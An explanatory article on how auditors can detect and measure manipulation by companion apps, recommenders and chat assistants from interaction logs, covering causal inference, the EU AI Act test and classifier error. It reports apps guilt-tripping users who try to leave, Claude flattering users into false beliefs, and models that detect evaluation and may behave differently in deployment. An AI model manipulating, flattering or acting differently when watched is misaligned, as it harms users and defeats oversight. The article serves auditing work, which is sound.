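# Auditing deployed AI systems for manipulation from their interaction logs

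## The audit problem and the statistics it needs

Recommender systems, companion apps and chat assistants use data about each person to choose what to show or say to them. A video platform ranks clips by a user's viewing history. A companion app, which offers a simulated friend or partner, bases its replies on the current conversation and on stored information about earlier ones. The companies that run these systems keep records of what the system did and what the user did next (interaction logs), usually to improve the product. An outside auditor working for a regulator, a court or a research group might use the same logs to ask whether the system manipulates its users, and how strongly.

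Here, influence means any causal effect of the system on a user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, good or bad. Manipulation is influence that also meets some further test, such as being hidden or bypassing the user's judgement, and definitions differ on what that test is. Most of the difficulty in identifying either is in showing causation. A log records that a user kept talking after the app said something, but even reading more of the log may not show whether the user kept talking because the app said it.

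### Before release, from outside, and from the records

Developers can test for manipulation before releasing a system. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 recruited participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and were randomly assigned to one of three conditions: a chat with a model that had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques, a chat with a model that had only the covert goal, or a set of information cards with no model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the treatment, so a systematic difference in their beliefs afterwards is an effect of the treatment. In the public policy studies, an automated grader found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies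 when the model had explicit instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal.

That is clean causal evidence about a somewhat artificial situation. The experimenters supplied the covert goal, invented the funds and supplements, and put a small bonus at stake. The results also generalised poorly across countries, with outcomes in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the general point that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. It adds that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently once deployed.

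Researchers outside the company can send test queries to the live system instead. Academics have usually called this an "algorithm audit". *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), for example, adopts a definition in which the auditor queries a system repeatedly and infers how it works from the outputs. The queries often come from sock puppets, which are scripted accounts that imitate users. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six companion apps in roughly this way. In each of 200 trials per app, a language model wrote the user's side of a short conversation, the researchers then sent a goodbye, and two coders classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or a hint of something left unsaid. The rate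 ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, the wellness service Flourish, used no such tactics.

Sock puppets rather than people sent the 1,200 goodbyes, so the audit could measure what the apps say to a new user after four exchanges, but not whether people stay. To measure that, De Freitas and colleagues ran a separate randomised experiment with their own chatbot. Participants sent an average of 3.60 further messages when told that the chatbot had one more thing to say, compared with 0.23 after a plain farewell. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) lists other weaknesses of sock puppets: their behaviour depends on the auditor's assumptions about users, most platforms' terms forbid them, and some recommenders may be able to detect them and respond differently.

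An audit from logs starts from what the deployed system did with its actual users, including people who have used it for two years and people having a bad week. For example, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, coded 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers 1.5 million interactions with Anthropic's Claude. But donated transcripts contain only what the user and the chatbot wrote. The company's own records can also hold very important information that these transcripts lack: the user profile, the hidden instructions, and the probability with which the system picked each reply.

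Few outsiders have worked with records of that kind. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) repeats a standard list of five methods for auditing platforms (reading code, scraping, two kinds of puppet account, and data from volunteers), which doesn't include analyzing a company's internal logs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns log review to regulators, while external researchers probe inputs and outputs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that how much access outsiders should get is unresolved. If an auditor does have the records, what they can do with them is a statistical question, which is easier to follow with an example.

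### An invented companion app

The app in this example and all its numbers are invented. When a user says goodbye, the app replies with either a plea ("Don't go yet, I'll be so alone") or a neutral goodbye. The outcome is whether the user then stays ten more minutes. The log contains 10,000 goodbyes, 4,000 from lonely users and 6,000 from everyone else, and it records which users the app had classed as lonely.

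The *context* is everything the system used to choose its reply. In a real product, that would include the conversation so far, stored memory, the user profile and hidden instructions. Here it is only whether the user is lonely. The *policy* is the rule, usually involving chance, by which the system chooses an action in a given context. This app pleads with lonely users with probability 0.8 and with other users with probability 0.2. That is the *logging policy*, because it was running when the company recorded the data. The auditor wants to evaluate a different policy, the *target policy*, such as one that always says a neutral goodbye. Estimating how a target policy would perform from data recorded under a different policy is called *off-policy evaluation*. Recommendation firms routinely use it to screen new systems before trying them on customers. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*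 (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service choosing what to put at the top of a home page.

The *propensity* is the probability that the logging policy would choose the action it took, given the context. A plea to a lonely user has a propensity of 0.8 and a neutral goodbye has 0.2. For other users, these probabilities are reversed. Some companies log propensities. The advertising firm Criteo released a record of over 103 million ad displays, each with the context, the products shown, the propensity and whether the user clicked. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the first public dataset of its type with accurately logged propensities.

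Every goodbye has two possible outcomes: what the user would do after a plea, and what the same user would do at the same moment after a neutral reply. The effect of the plea on that user at that moment is the difference between the two. The log can record only one outcome, and the other is called the *counterfactual outcome*. An auditor therefore can't observe the effect for any single goodbye and can hope to recover only averages over many.

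Because the example is invented, the averages are known in advance. Among lonely users, 60% stay after a plea and 40% after a neutral goodbye, an effect of 20 percentage points. Among other users the rates are 15% and 10%, an effect of 5 points. Lonely users account for four goodbyes in ten, so the average effect over the whole log is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 points. That is the right answer, and it is what a sound method ought to return. The log itself looks like this:

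| User | App's reply | Goodbyes | Stayed ten more minutes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | Plea | 3,200 | 1,920 | 60% |
| Lonely | Neutral | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Other | Plea | 1,200 | 180 | 15% |
| Other | Neutral | 4,800 | 480 | 10% |

### The naive comparison

Comparing everyone who received a plea with everyone who did not gives an estimate three times the true average effect. Of the 4,400 users who received a plea, 2,100 (47.7%) stayed, compared with 800 of the 5,600 who received a neutral goodbye (14.3%), a gap of 33 points.

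The arithmetic is correct, but the two groups contain different people. Lonely users received 73% of the pleas and only 14% of the neutral goodbyes, and they tend to linger whatever the app replies. Suppose the plea had no effect, so that 40% of lonely users and 10% of the others stayed after either message. Of the 4,400 users who received a plea, 1,400 would still have stayed. That is 31.8%, compared with 14.3% in the neutral group, a gap of more than 17 points. The remaining 16 points or so are a real effect, but it is the effect on the users who received pleas. It exceeds the average of 11 points because most of those users were lonely, and a plea affects lonely users most.

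Statisticians call this *confounding*: something affects both which action the system takes and how the user then behaves, and so distorts the comparison. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of Microsoft's search advertising, retells the textbook example from medicine. Among kidney-stone patients, 78% of the 350 who had open surgery recovered, compared with 83% of the 350 who had a less invasive procedure. Yet surgery had the higher recovery rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to the milder cases, which raised its overall recovery rate. Separating the patients by stone size reverses the comparison, whereas separating lonely users from the others in the companion app only shrinks the apparent effect.

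Systems that tailor their actions to each user routinely produce confounding, because the user's characteristics determine the action. Bottou and colleagues found this problem in the logs of the Bing search engine. People clicked the second advertisement on a page more often when the system rated the top one as highly clickable (7.5% against 6.2%), probably because both the rating and the click rate rise when the person is shopping. When the researchers split the pages by the second advertisement's own rating, the relation reversed. They still did not trust the result, because a factor they had not considered could have reversed it again.

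Real chat logs present nearly the same problem as the invented example. In the 19 donated logs, a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would run more than twice as long as after other messages. Chatbots may keep people talking by flirting with them, but a user who is already absorbed is also more likely to start or invite such talk. Moore and colleagues write only that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement". Their analysis adjusted for how far into the conversation the message came, but could not adjust for how attached the user already was.

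### What the log can determine

Without the loneliness field, the invented log gives the auditor only four numbers: 2,100 stayed out of 4,400, and 800 out of 5,600. The population described above would produce these numbers, but so would one in which the plea has no effect, and 63.3% of lonely users and 6.1% of the others stay whatever the app replies. No analysis of these totals can therefore distinguish an effect of 11 points from an effect of zero, even if the log held ten billion goodbyes in the same proportions.

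A quantity is *identifiable* if, under stated assumptions, an unlimited amount of the logged data would determine it uniquely. An estimate based on too few goodbyes is imprecise, and more data fixes that. If the quantity is not identifiable, more of the same data won't help, and the auditor needs either different data or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend.

With the loneliness field restored, the average effect is identifiable because of how the app chose its replies. Among lonely users, it chose at random with fixed probabilities, regardless of anything else about them. The 3,200 lonely users who received a plea and the 800 who did not are therefore alike on average, even in ways the log does not record. Bottou and colleagues give this as the reason for randomising, since a random choice is independent of every confounder, including those nobody has listed. This condition is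 called "unconfoundedness", and Douglas and colleagues note that it holds by construction when whoever designs the logging policy randomises on the basis of the recorded context. But an outside auditor did not design the policy. If, for example, the app also pleaded more often with paying subscribers and the log left subscriptions out, the choice within each group would also depend on subscription status, and the auditor might have no way to notice.

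The example also assumes that the outcome of a goodbye depends only on the reply to that goodbye. Douglas and colleagues treat this assumption as reasonable for a single recommendation slot and doubtful where users affect one another. It is also doubtful for a companion, because a user who has heard the plea on thirty evenings may respond to it differently on the next.

Finally, *overlap* requires that every action the target policy might take had some chance of being taken under the logging policy in the same context. The invented app meets this condition because a lonely user had a one-in-five chance of getting a neutral goodbye. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) points out that a policy that sometimes picks at random will generally meet it. Many deployed systems always take the action they score highest, and *Cross-Domain Off-Policy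 Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) states that existing methods cannot evaluate the actions such a system did not take.

Suppose the app had pleaded with every lonely user. The log would then show that 60% of them stayed, but not how many would have stayed after a neutral goodbye. That share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the effect of pleading on lonely users could be anywhere from minus 40 to plus 60 percentage points, even if the log were otherwise complete. An auditor could still estimate the effect of no longer pleading with the other users, because the log contains examples of both replies to them. But evidence of the effect on lonely users, whom an auditor of this app would most want to protect, would have to come from outside the log.

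## Deciding what to measure

The 11 points in the example are the effect of one kind of reply on whether people stay ten more minutes. That effect alone isn't evidence of manipulation, because an app that answered a goodbye with "Your train leaves in five minutes" would also change how long people stay, without manipulating them. So the auditor has to decide both what would make an influence manipulative and which effect to estimate. Statisticians use the word *estimand* for the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate, and they want it written down before anyone chooses a method.

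### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, even between people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four elements that existing definitions combine in different ways: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It does not settle on a definition of its own. The paper focuses on systems that manipulate although no designer wanted them to, so a company's good intentions would not rule out manipulation.

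A system has an *incentive* to change a user if the change raises its reward during training. To check for one, an analyst can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's action, through whatever the action affects, to the reward, and look for a path that runs through the user's state of mind. If the invented company trains its app on minutes of use, such a path exists because the plea makes the user feel guilty, the guilty user stays, and the extra minutes count as reward. The log records the plea and the minutes but not the guilt. It may not show what was rewarded either, so an auditor may have to find that in training code or documents. Even then, the reward may not explain the plea. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model can learn manipulative behavior by imitating its training text, including novels, and that a system with an incentive may never act on it because it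 lacks the data or training.

*Intent* is included to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. One proposal they review, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, roughly requires that the system took the action, that it had an alternative, and that no alternative had a higher expected payoff under the system's own model of the world. The invented log shows that the app pleaded and that it could have done otherwise, since one lonely user in five got a neutral goodbye. It can't show what the app expected to happen, because a language model's picture of the world can't be exported as a field in a log. Pleading at 3,200 of 4,000 goodbyes from lonely users is too regular to be an accident, but a crude hand-written rule would leave the same trace.

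*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it and do not agree. A log that holds everything the app told the user can show that the company never disclosed how the app chooses its replies. It does not establish what the user understood, and asking afterwards may not help much, since the question itself can prompt people to say yes. It is also unclear what the user must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert. Users in the example can see the app's plea, but they cannot see that it pleads with lonely people four times as often as with others.

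On one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action *harms* a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. An auditor can try to make that comparison for anything the log records, such as minutes and messages, but the log doesn't record whether someone was better off. A lonely user who stays may sleep worse, or may have a slightly less miserable evening. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people what they want, for example how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month. Goodbyes are an unusually good place to look because they give a rough answer to that kind of question in the log itself. The answer is rough because people also change their minds unprompted. In the example, 22% would stay after a neutral reply.

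Some researchers would class all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it causes harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more. Such a program has to influence pupils to be useful, and pupils can ask for that influence.

### The legal test in the EU

An auditor working for a European regulator has less freedom to choose the definition. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to Article 5(1)(a). The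 European Commission's non-binding guidelines, *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, divide the provision into four conditions. For the ban to apply, all four must hold, and a plausible causal link must connect the technique to the behaviour and the behaviour to the harm.

One condition is that somebody has placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it, which is true of any deployed product. The system must also deploy a technique that is subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. Despite the word "purposefully", the European Commission includes systems that learned the technique without anyone intending it, and cites Carroll and colleagues on how that can happen. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions, so it matters how regularly the pleas appear in the log. Covertness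 matters less than it does to Carroll and colleagues, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. A plea to stay might qualify on that ground, or as deceptive if a regulator treats "I'll be so alone" as a false statement.

The technique must then have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. A technique does this if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. An auditor with a good log can estimate the causal effect of the technique on people's decisions. Impairment is harder to establish, because if a plea keeps an extra 20 of every 100 lonely users on an app, some of them may have considered the app's words and freely decided to stay.

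No particular number of points would be decisive. The Commission borrows from consumer law, where authorities ask how a practice would affect an average consumer. It notes that this "is not a statistical test", so nobody has to prove that the practice swayed a given percentage of people. For AI systems, it proposes considering the effect on the average member of the targeted group, or on particular individuals where the manipulation is highly personalised. The effects need not have happened yet, provided there is sufficient indication that they are likely. Information about the system's real-life impact is part of the evidence. An estimate from a log can therefore support a case, but a regulator could also bring one without it.

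Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission would weigh the harm's severity, scale, duration, reversibility and cumulative effects, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Short-term, reversible effects, such as ten extra minutes with a chatbot, count for less unless they are frequent. The invented app falls between two of the Commission's examples. A companion that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, illustrates the kind of harm the ban is meant to prevent. The ban does not cover a companion that is human-like and engaging but avoids other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm. Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerabilities, covers only those due to age, disability and specific social or economic situations. The Commission does not count loneliness among these, but it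 adds that exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

### Seven effects of a conversation

Measuring either the philosophers' harm or the lawyers' distortion requires estimating a causal effect, but "the effect of the chatbot" is ambiguous. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) distinguishes several meanings for political scientists who use chatbots in experiments. The table applies the main seven to the companion app. Y is the outcome a user would have under the condition in its brackets, and E is the average over users.

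| Effect of | Definition | Question about the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | What happens if the company puts a user in one test group and not another? |
| Opening message | E[Y(a₀) − Y(a₀′)] | Does it matter how the app starts the conversation? |
| Policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | What if the app answered goodbyes by a different rule? |
| Message, given the history | E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)] | After the same conversation, does a plea keep more users than a neutral goodbye? |
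| Whole conversation | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | What if the user had had that conversation and not this one? |
| Feature | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | Does guilt in the app's replies keep people? |
| Cumulative exposure | E[Y(e) − Y(e′)] | What do thirty pleas do that three do not? |

Randomising the chatbot does not answer all of these. Fresh and Shin give the example of a study of whether civil conversation improves attitudes to democratic institutions. The researcher randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot, and a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil one. The chatbot opens both conversations in the same way. The therapist soon steers it back to politeness, but the troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. Only the troll has a very uncivil conversation, partly because of what the troll was like beforehand, and that may well also affect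 the troll's attitude to democracy.

Comparing everyone assigned the uncivil chatbot with everyone assigned the civil one, however rude their conversations turned out, still gives a valid estimate of the effect of assignment, but not of the effect of incivility. If the researcher instead groups the transcripts by how rude they were and compares attitudes, she loses the benefit of randomisation, because the groups may contain different kinds of people. A partial solution is to treat the assignment as an *instrument*, a random push towards ruder conversation, and to estimate the effect of rudeness only for people whose conversations the push made ruder. This works only if the push changes attitudes through rudeness alone (and not, say, by making conversations longer) and makes nobody's conversation more polite. Fresh and Shin call these assumptions demanding.

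An auditor of the companion app could easily make the same mistake with cumulative exposure. Anyone who has received thirty pleas this month has said goodbye at least thirty times, so comparing people who received many pleas with people who received few largely means comparing heavy users with light users.

The effects of individual features are also hard to separate because each message combines many of them, and randomising the exact message doesn't solve this. De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative farewells they collected into six tactics, one of which was pressing the user with questions. If such a reply keeps people talking, the pressure may be the cause, or people may just tend to answer questions.

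### Which effects suit an audit

The policy effect should usually come first. The policy is what the company chose to run and what a regulator could order it to change, and its effect covers every user, including those who ignored the plea. The effect is also among the easiest to identify, but only if the policy stays fixed. If the app learns from one user's conversations how to treat the next, there is no fixed rule to evaluate. A drawback, as Fresh and Shin note, is that a policy bundles many things. A new version of the app might plead more, remember more and write better jokes, and the difference between versions would combine the effects of all three changes. An auditor can limit this problem by choosing a target policy that differs from the deployed one only in its replies to goodbyes.

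The effect of a message given the conversation history should come second, because the legal test requires a link between the technique and the behaviour. Fresh and Shin are pessimistic about estimating this effect. The history an analyst sees may omit user traits that influence both the next message and the outcome, some replies may never occur after certain histories, and real conversations vary so much that almost no history occurs twice.

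Omitted traits are less of a problem for an auditor with the company's full records than for an analyst with only transcripts. If the log holds everything the app used to choose its reply, as it does in the example, any remaining randomness in that choice is close to the turn-by-turn randomisation that Fresh and Shin recommend to experimenters.

The variety of conversations remains a problem even with full records. Fresh and Shin suggest grouping histories into types, estimating the effect within each type and averaging the results. The 20 points for lonely users and 5 points for others are within-type effects, and 11 is their weighted average. With a real app, though, grouping can reintroduce confounding if it discards information the system used.

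Cumulative exposure is closest to the harms that worry the Commission, such as dependence. An auditor can treat it as a policy effect over a longer period, estimating how three months of one policy would affect users compared with three months of another. This is much harder to estimate than the effect at a single goodbye, but it does not require comparing people who differ in how much they use the app. The effect of a whole conversation is probably best left unmeasured, because a valid estimate would require the conversations people had to be unrelated to their own characteristics.

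### Compared with what?

The size of a policy's effect depends on which policy it is compared with. In the invented log, the deployed policy keeps 29% of users. An always-neutral policy would keep 22%, so the deployed policy's effect is 7 points. Always pleading would keep 33%, 11 points more than the always-neutral policy. Those 11 points measure the effect of pleading with every user, but the company pleaded with only some of them. An auditor who reports 11 points as the effect of the deployed app overstates it by more than half.

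| Comparison policy | Share of users who would stay | Effect of the deployed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 22% | +7 points |
| Earlier version that pleads with 20% of all users | 24.2% | +4.8 points |
| Random: pleads with 44% of users, regardless of loneliness | 26.8% | +2.2 points |
| Always pleads | 33% | −4 points |

An earlier version is a natural comparison when the complaint is about an update. But if the earlier version also pleaded, as in the table, the comparison understates the influence. A company could pass every such audit by making its app slightly more manipulative each year. If the auditor simply compares last year's log with this year's, differences may also come from changes in the users.

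The random policy in the table pleads exactly as often as the deployed one, 44% of the time, but does so regardless of whether the user is lonely. The company gains the remaining 2.2 points by directing its pleas at lonely users. This figure is useful, but it doesn't include the effect of pleading itself.

Having no system at all may seem the purest baseline. For recommenders, Carroll and colleagues ask what it would mean: random recommendations, a feed in order of time, a competitor's product or no platform. The last of these also changes which outcomes make sense, because nobody can spend ten more minutes in an app they do not have. The auditor would need an outcome that exists without the app, such as sleep or time with friends, and the log is unlikely to contain it. (How people's preferences would have drifted without the system is a related and harder question.)

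For this app, an always-neutral policy is the best main comparison, because it removes the conduct in question and changes nothing else. But the auditor should define "neutral" carefully. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the information cards used as the control also favoured one side, so the experiments compared chatting with the model to slanted reading rather than balanced reading. The auditor should write out the neutral reply word for word before looking at the results, so that no one can choose a baseline to produce a large effect, or none.

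### An effect and a ground

An auditor should have to prove two things before reporting manipulative influence. The first is that the system changed a stated outcome compared with a stated policy. The second is a separate reason for calling the influence manipulative, such as a false statement, hidden selection of vulnerable people or likely harm. In the invented case, the effect is 7 points, and the reason might be that the app singles out lonely people, without telling them, just after they have said they want to leave.

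Neither part can substitute for the other. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds in response to honest arguments as well as manipulative cues. The ground therefore has to concern the same conduct that produced the effect. The example meets this requirement because the deployed and neutral policies differ only in the pleas.

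One objection to this standard is that it passes systems that try to manipulate people and fail. The app's 4,400 pleas produced a net 700 extra stays. If they had produced none, the app would pass, even though it had tried to make thousands of people feel guilty about leaving. Akbulut and colleagues hold that the process of manipulation harms people whatever its outcome, because it doesn't respect their ability to think for themselves. The AI Act also covers systems whose objective is to distort behaviour, and harm that is only reasonably likely.

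A failed attempt at manipulation can still be wrong, and sometimes illegal, so auditors should report attempts separately from influence, using what the app said as evidence. They should also be slow to conclude that an attempt failed. A plea to stay that keeps some users and drives away as many others has an average effect of zero, even though it influenced both groups.

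## Searching transcripts for manipulative conduct

The invented log labels every reply as a plea or a neutral goodbye, but a real log contains only the text of the replies, often millions of them, so somebody has to decide which ones are pleas. Sorting them is a sensible first step in an audit. It needs no data beyond the transcripts, but it requires a written definition of a plea, people or a model to apply that definition, and an estimate of their error rate.

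### Coding replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues chose their categories after reading the replies companion apps gave to their scripted users. Two of the authors then independently coded all 1,200 replies. The table shows how often each tactic appeared among the manipulative replies. The shares add to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The last column comes from the team's separate experiment with 1,161 people, where the average after a plain farewell was 0.23.

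| Tactic | What the app does | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 |
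| Restraint | Talks as if the user may not go | 13.4% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nobody had said it | 3.2% | Not tested |

The rate of manipulative replies was 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika and 26.5% for Character.ai, all between the extremes of PolyBuzz (59%) and Chai. With 200 replies per app, each figure has a margin of error of roughly five to seven points, so the difference between PolyBuzz and Talkie could be due to sampling error.

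The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with scores between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they had devised the categories together, so their agreement doesn't show that an outsider would classify the same messages as manipulative. The scheme counts "You're leaving already?" as manipulation, for example, though many people say it to their friends. An auditor whose findings may be used in court would do better to have one group write the definition and another apply it.

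An auditor must also find the goodbyes in the log. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on the wellness app Flourish, 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier study of loneliness, and 23.2% of 2,650 with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In very long conversations, the share could exceed half. A rate of manipulation per goodbye therefore covers only a minority of conversations, disproportionately those of the most engaged users.

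### A week of conversations with Claude

Goodbyes are easy to find, but manipulative conduct by a general-purpose assistant could occur anywhere, so the search has to cover everything. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two outside institutions, searched 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", which is broader than manipulation. They distinguished three kinds. A conversation might distort what a person believes about the world, replace the person's value judgments with Claude's, or lead the person to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. None of these requires a hidden aim. Each conversation received a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and confirming someone's delusion about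 a government plot is severe.

To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated these and wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour in each. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone. This method produces rates and patterns, but no transcripts that an outsider could check or a regulator could use as evidence.

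Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, though each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate ratings were much more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

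When beliefs were at stake, the usual pattern was flattery. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves and asked Claude to confirm it. Claude did, and the users then built on the idea. Claude seldom invented the falsehood. Whether this flattery counts as manipulation depends on the definition, since the users asked for the influence, but an auditor who searched only for pressure and threats would miss it.

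The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because users who regret something may never return to say so.

A second dataset contained more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of influence, since someone who has come to believe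 a falsehood has no reason to complain. The comparison doesn't show that users liked the distortion, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

In the same rated interactions, the prevalence of moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers decline to attribute the rise to any model version because it unfolded over months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden step. Conversations also shifted towards riskier topics, although the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles. The people leaving ratings may also have changed, since models that make fewer basic mistakes draw fewer complaints about them, which leaves other kinds of feedback as a larger share of the ratings.

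### Rare conduct and false alarms

A classifier's errors matter much more when the conduct is rare. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of innocent cases it leaves unflagged. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and an auditor runs a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity over a million conversations. It flags 950 of the 1,000 manipulative conversations, but also 9,990 (1%) of the 999,000 others. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are right, and the flag rate of 1.09% is about eleven times the true rate of manipulation.

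In the invented companion app, 4,400 of 10,000 goodbyes received a plea. The same classifier would flag 4,180 of those pleas and 56 neutral replies, so nearly 99% of its flags would be correct.

The severe ratings in *Who's in Charge?* are closer to the first case. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the first screen. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 100 of those screened conversations as severe, it would produce that total even if none were severe. The researchers compared its ratings with one person's labels for 50 conversations. Of the 350 ratings, 74% matched exactly and 96% were within one level. That agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are far too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 1%, and a one-level error can turn a moderate rating into a severe one. The screening model also missed cases. In a separate check, it discarded 11.7%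 of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

If the error rates are known, an auditor can correct for them. Flags come from real cases that the classifier catches and innocent ones that it gets wrong:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

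Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models used as classifiers:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00094 ÷ 0.94, which is 0.001, or one in 1,000. The formula recovers the right rate but doesn't identify which 950 flags are correct.

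The auditor has to estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity by labelling a sample by hand and comparing those labels with the classifier's. When the conduct is rare, small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected rate. If the auditor estimated the specificity at 99.1%, the corrected rate would double to about two in 1,000. At 98.9%, it would fall slightly below zero. The auditor would need to label about 150,000 non-manipulative conversations to estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore pairs the corrected rate with a confidence interval, and proposes a way to allocate the hand-labelling that shortens the interval.

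*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the classifier is weak. If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, the formula divides by a number close to zero. An alternative called PPI++ avoids this division by starting from the rate in the hand-labelled sample and adjusting it according to how the classifier's flag rate in that sample differs from its flag rate in the rest of the data. But a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain, on average, only one manipulative conversation, which is too few for a reliable starting rate.

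It is usually better to concentrate labelling where cases are likely. If the auditor reads 1,000 of the 10,940 flagged conversations, about 87 will be real cases, which implies between 760 and 1,140 among all the flags. Reading 1,000 of the unflagged conversations would probably turn up nothing, and that result would be compatible with nearly 3,000 missed cases. The auditor can therefore show with 1,000 labels that there are at least 760 cases, but needs far more labels to rule out several thousand. The lower limit is more useful than the upper one for an audit that alleges misconduct.

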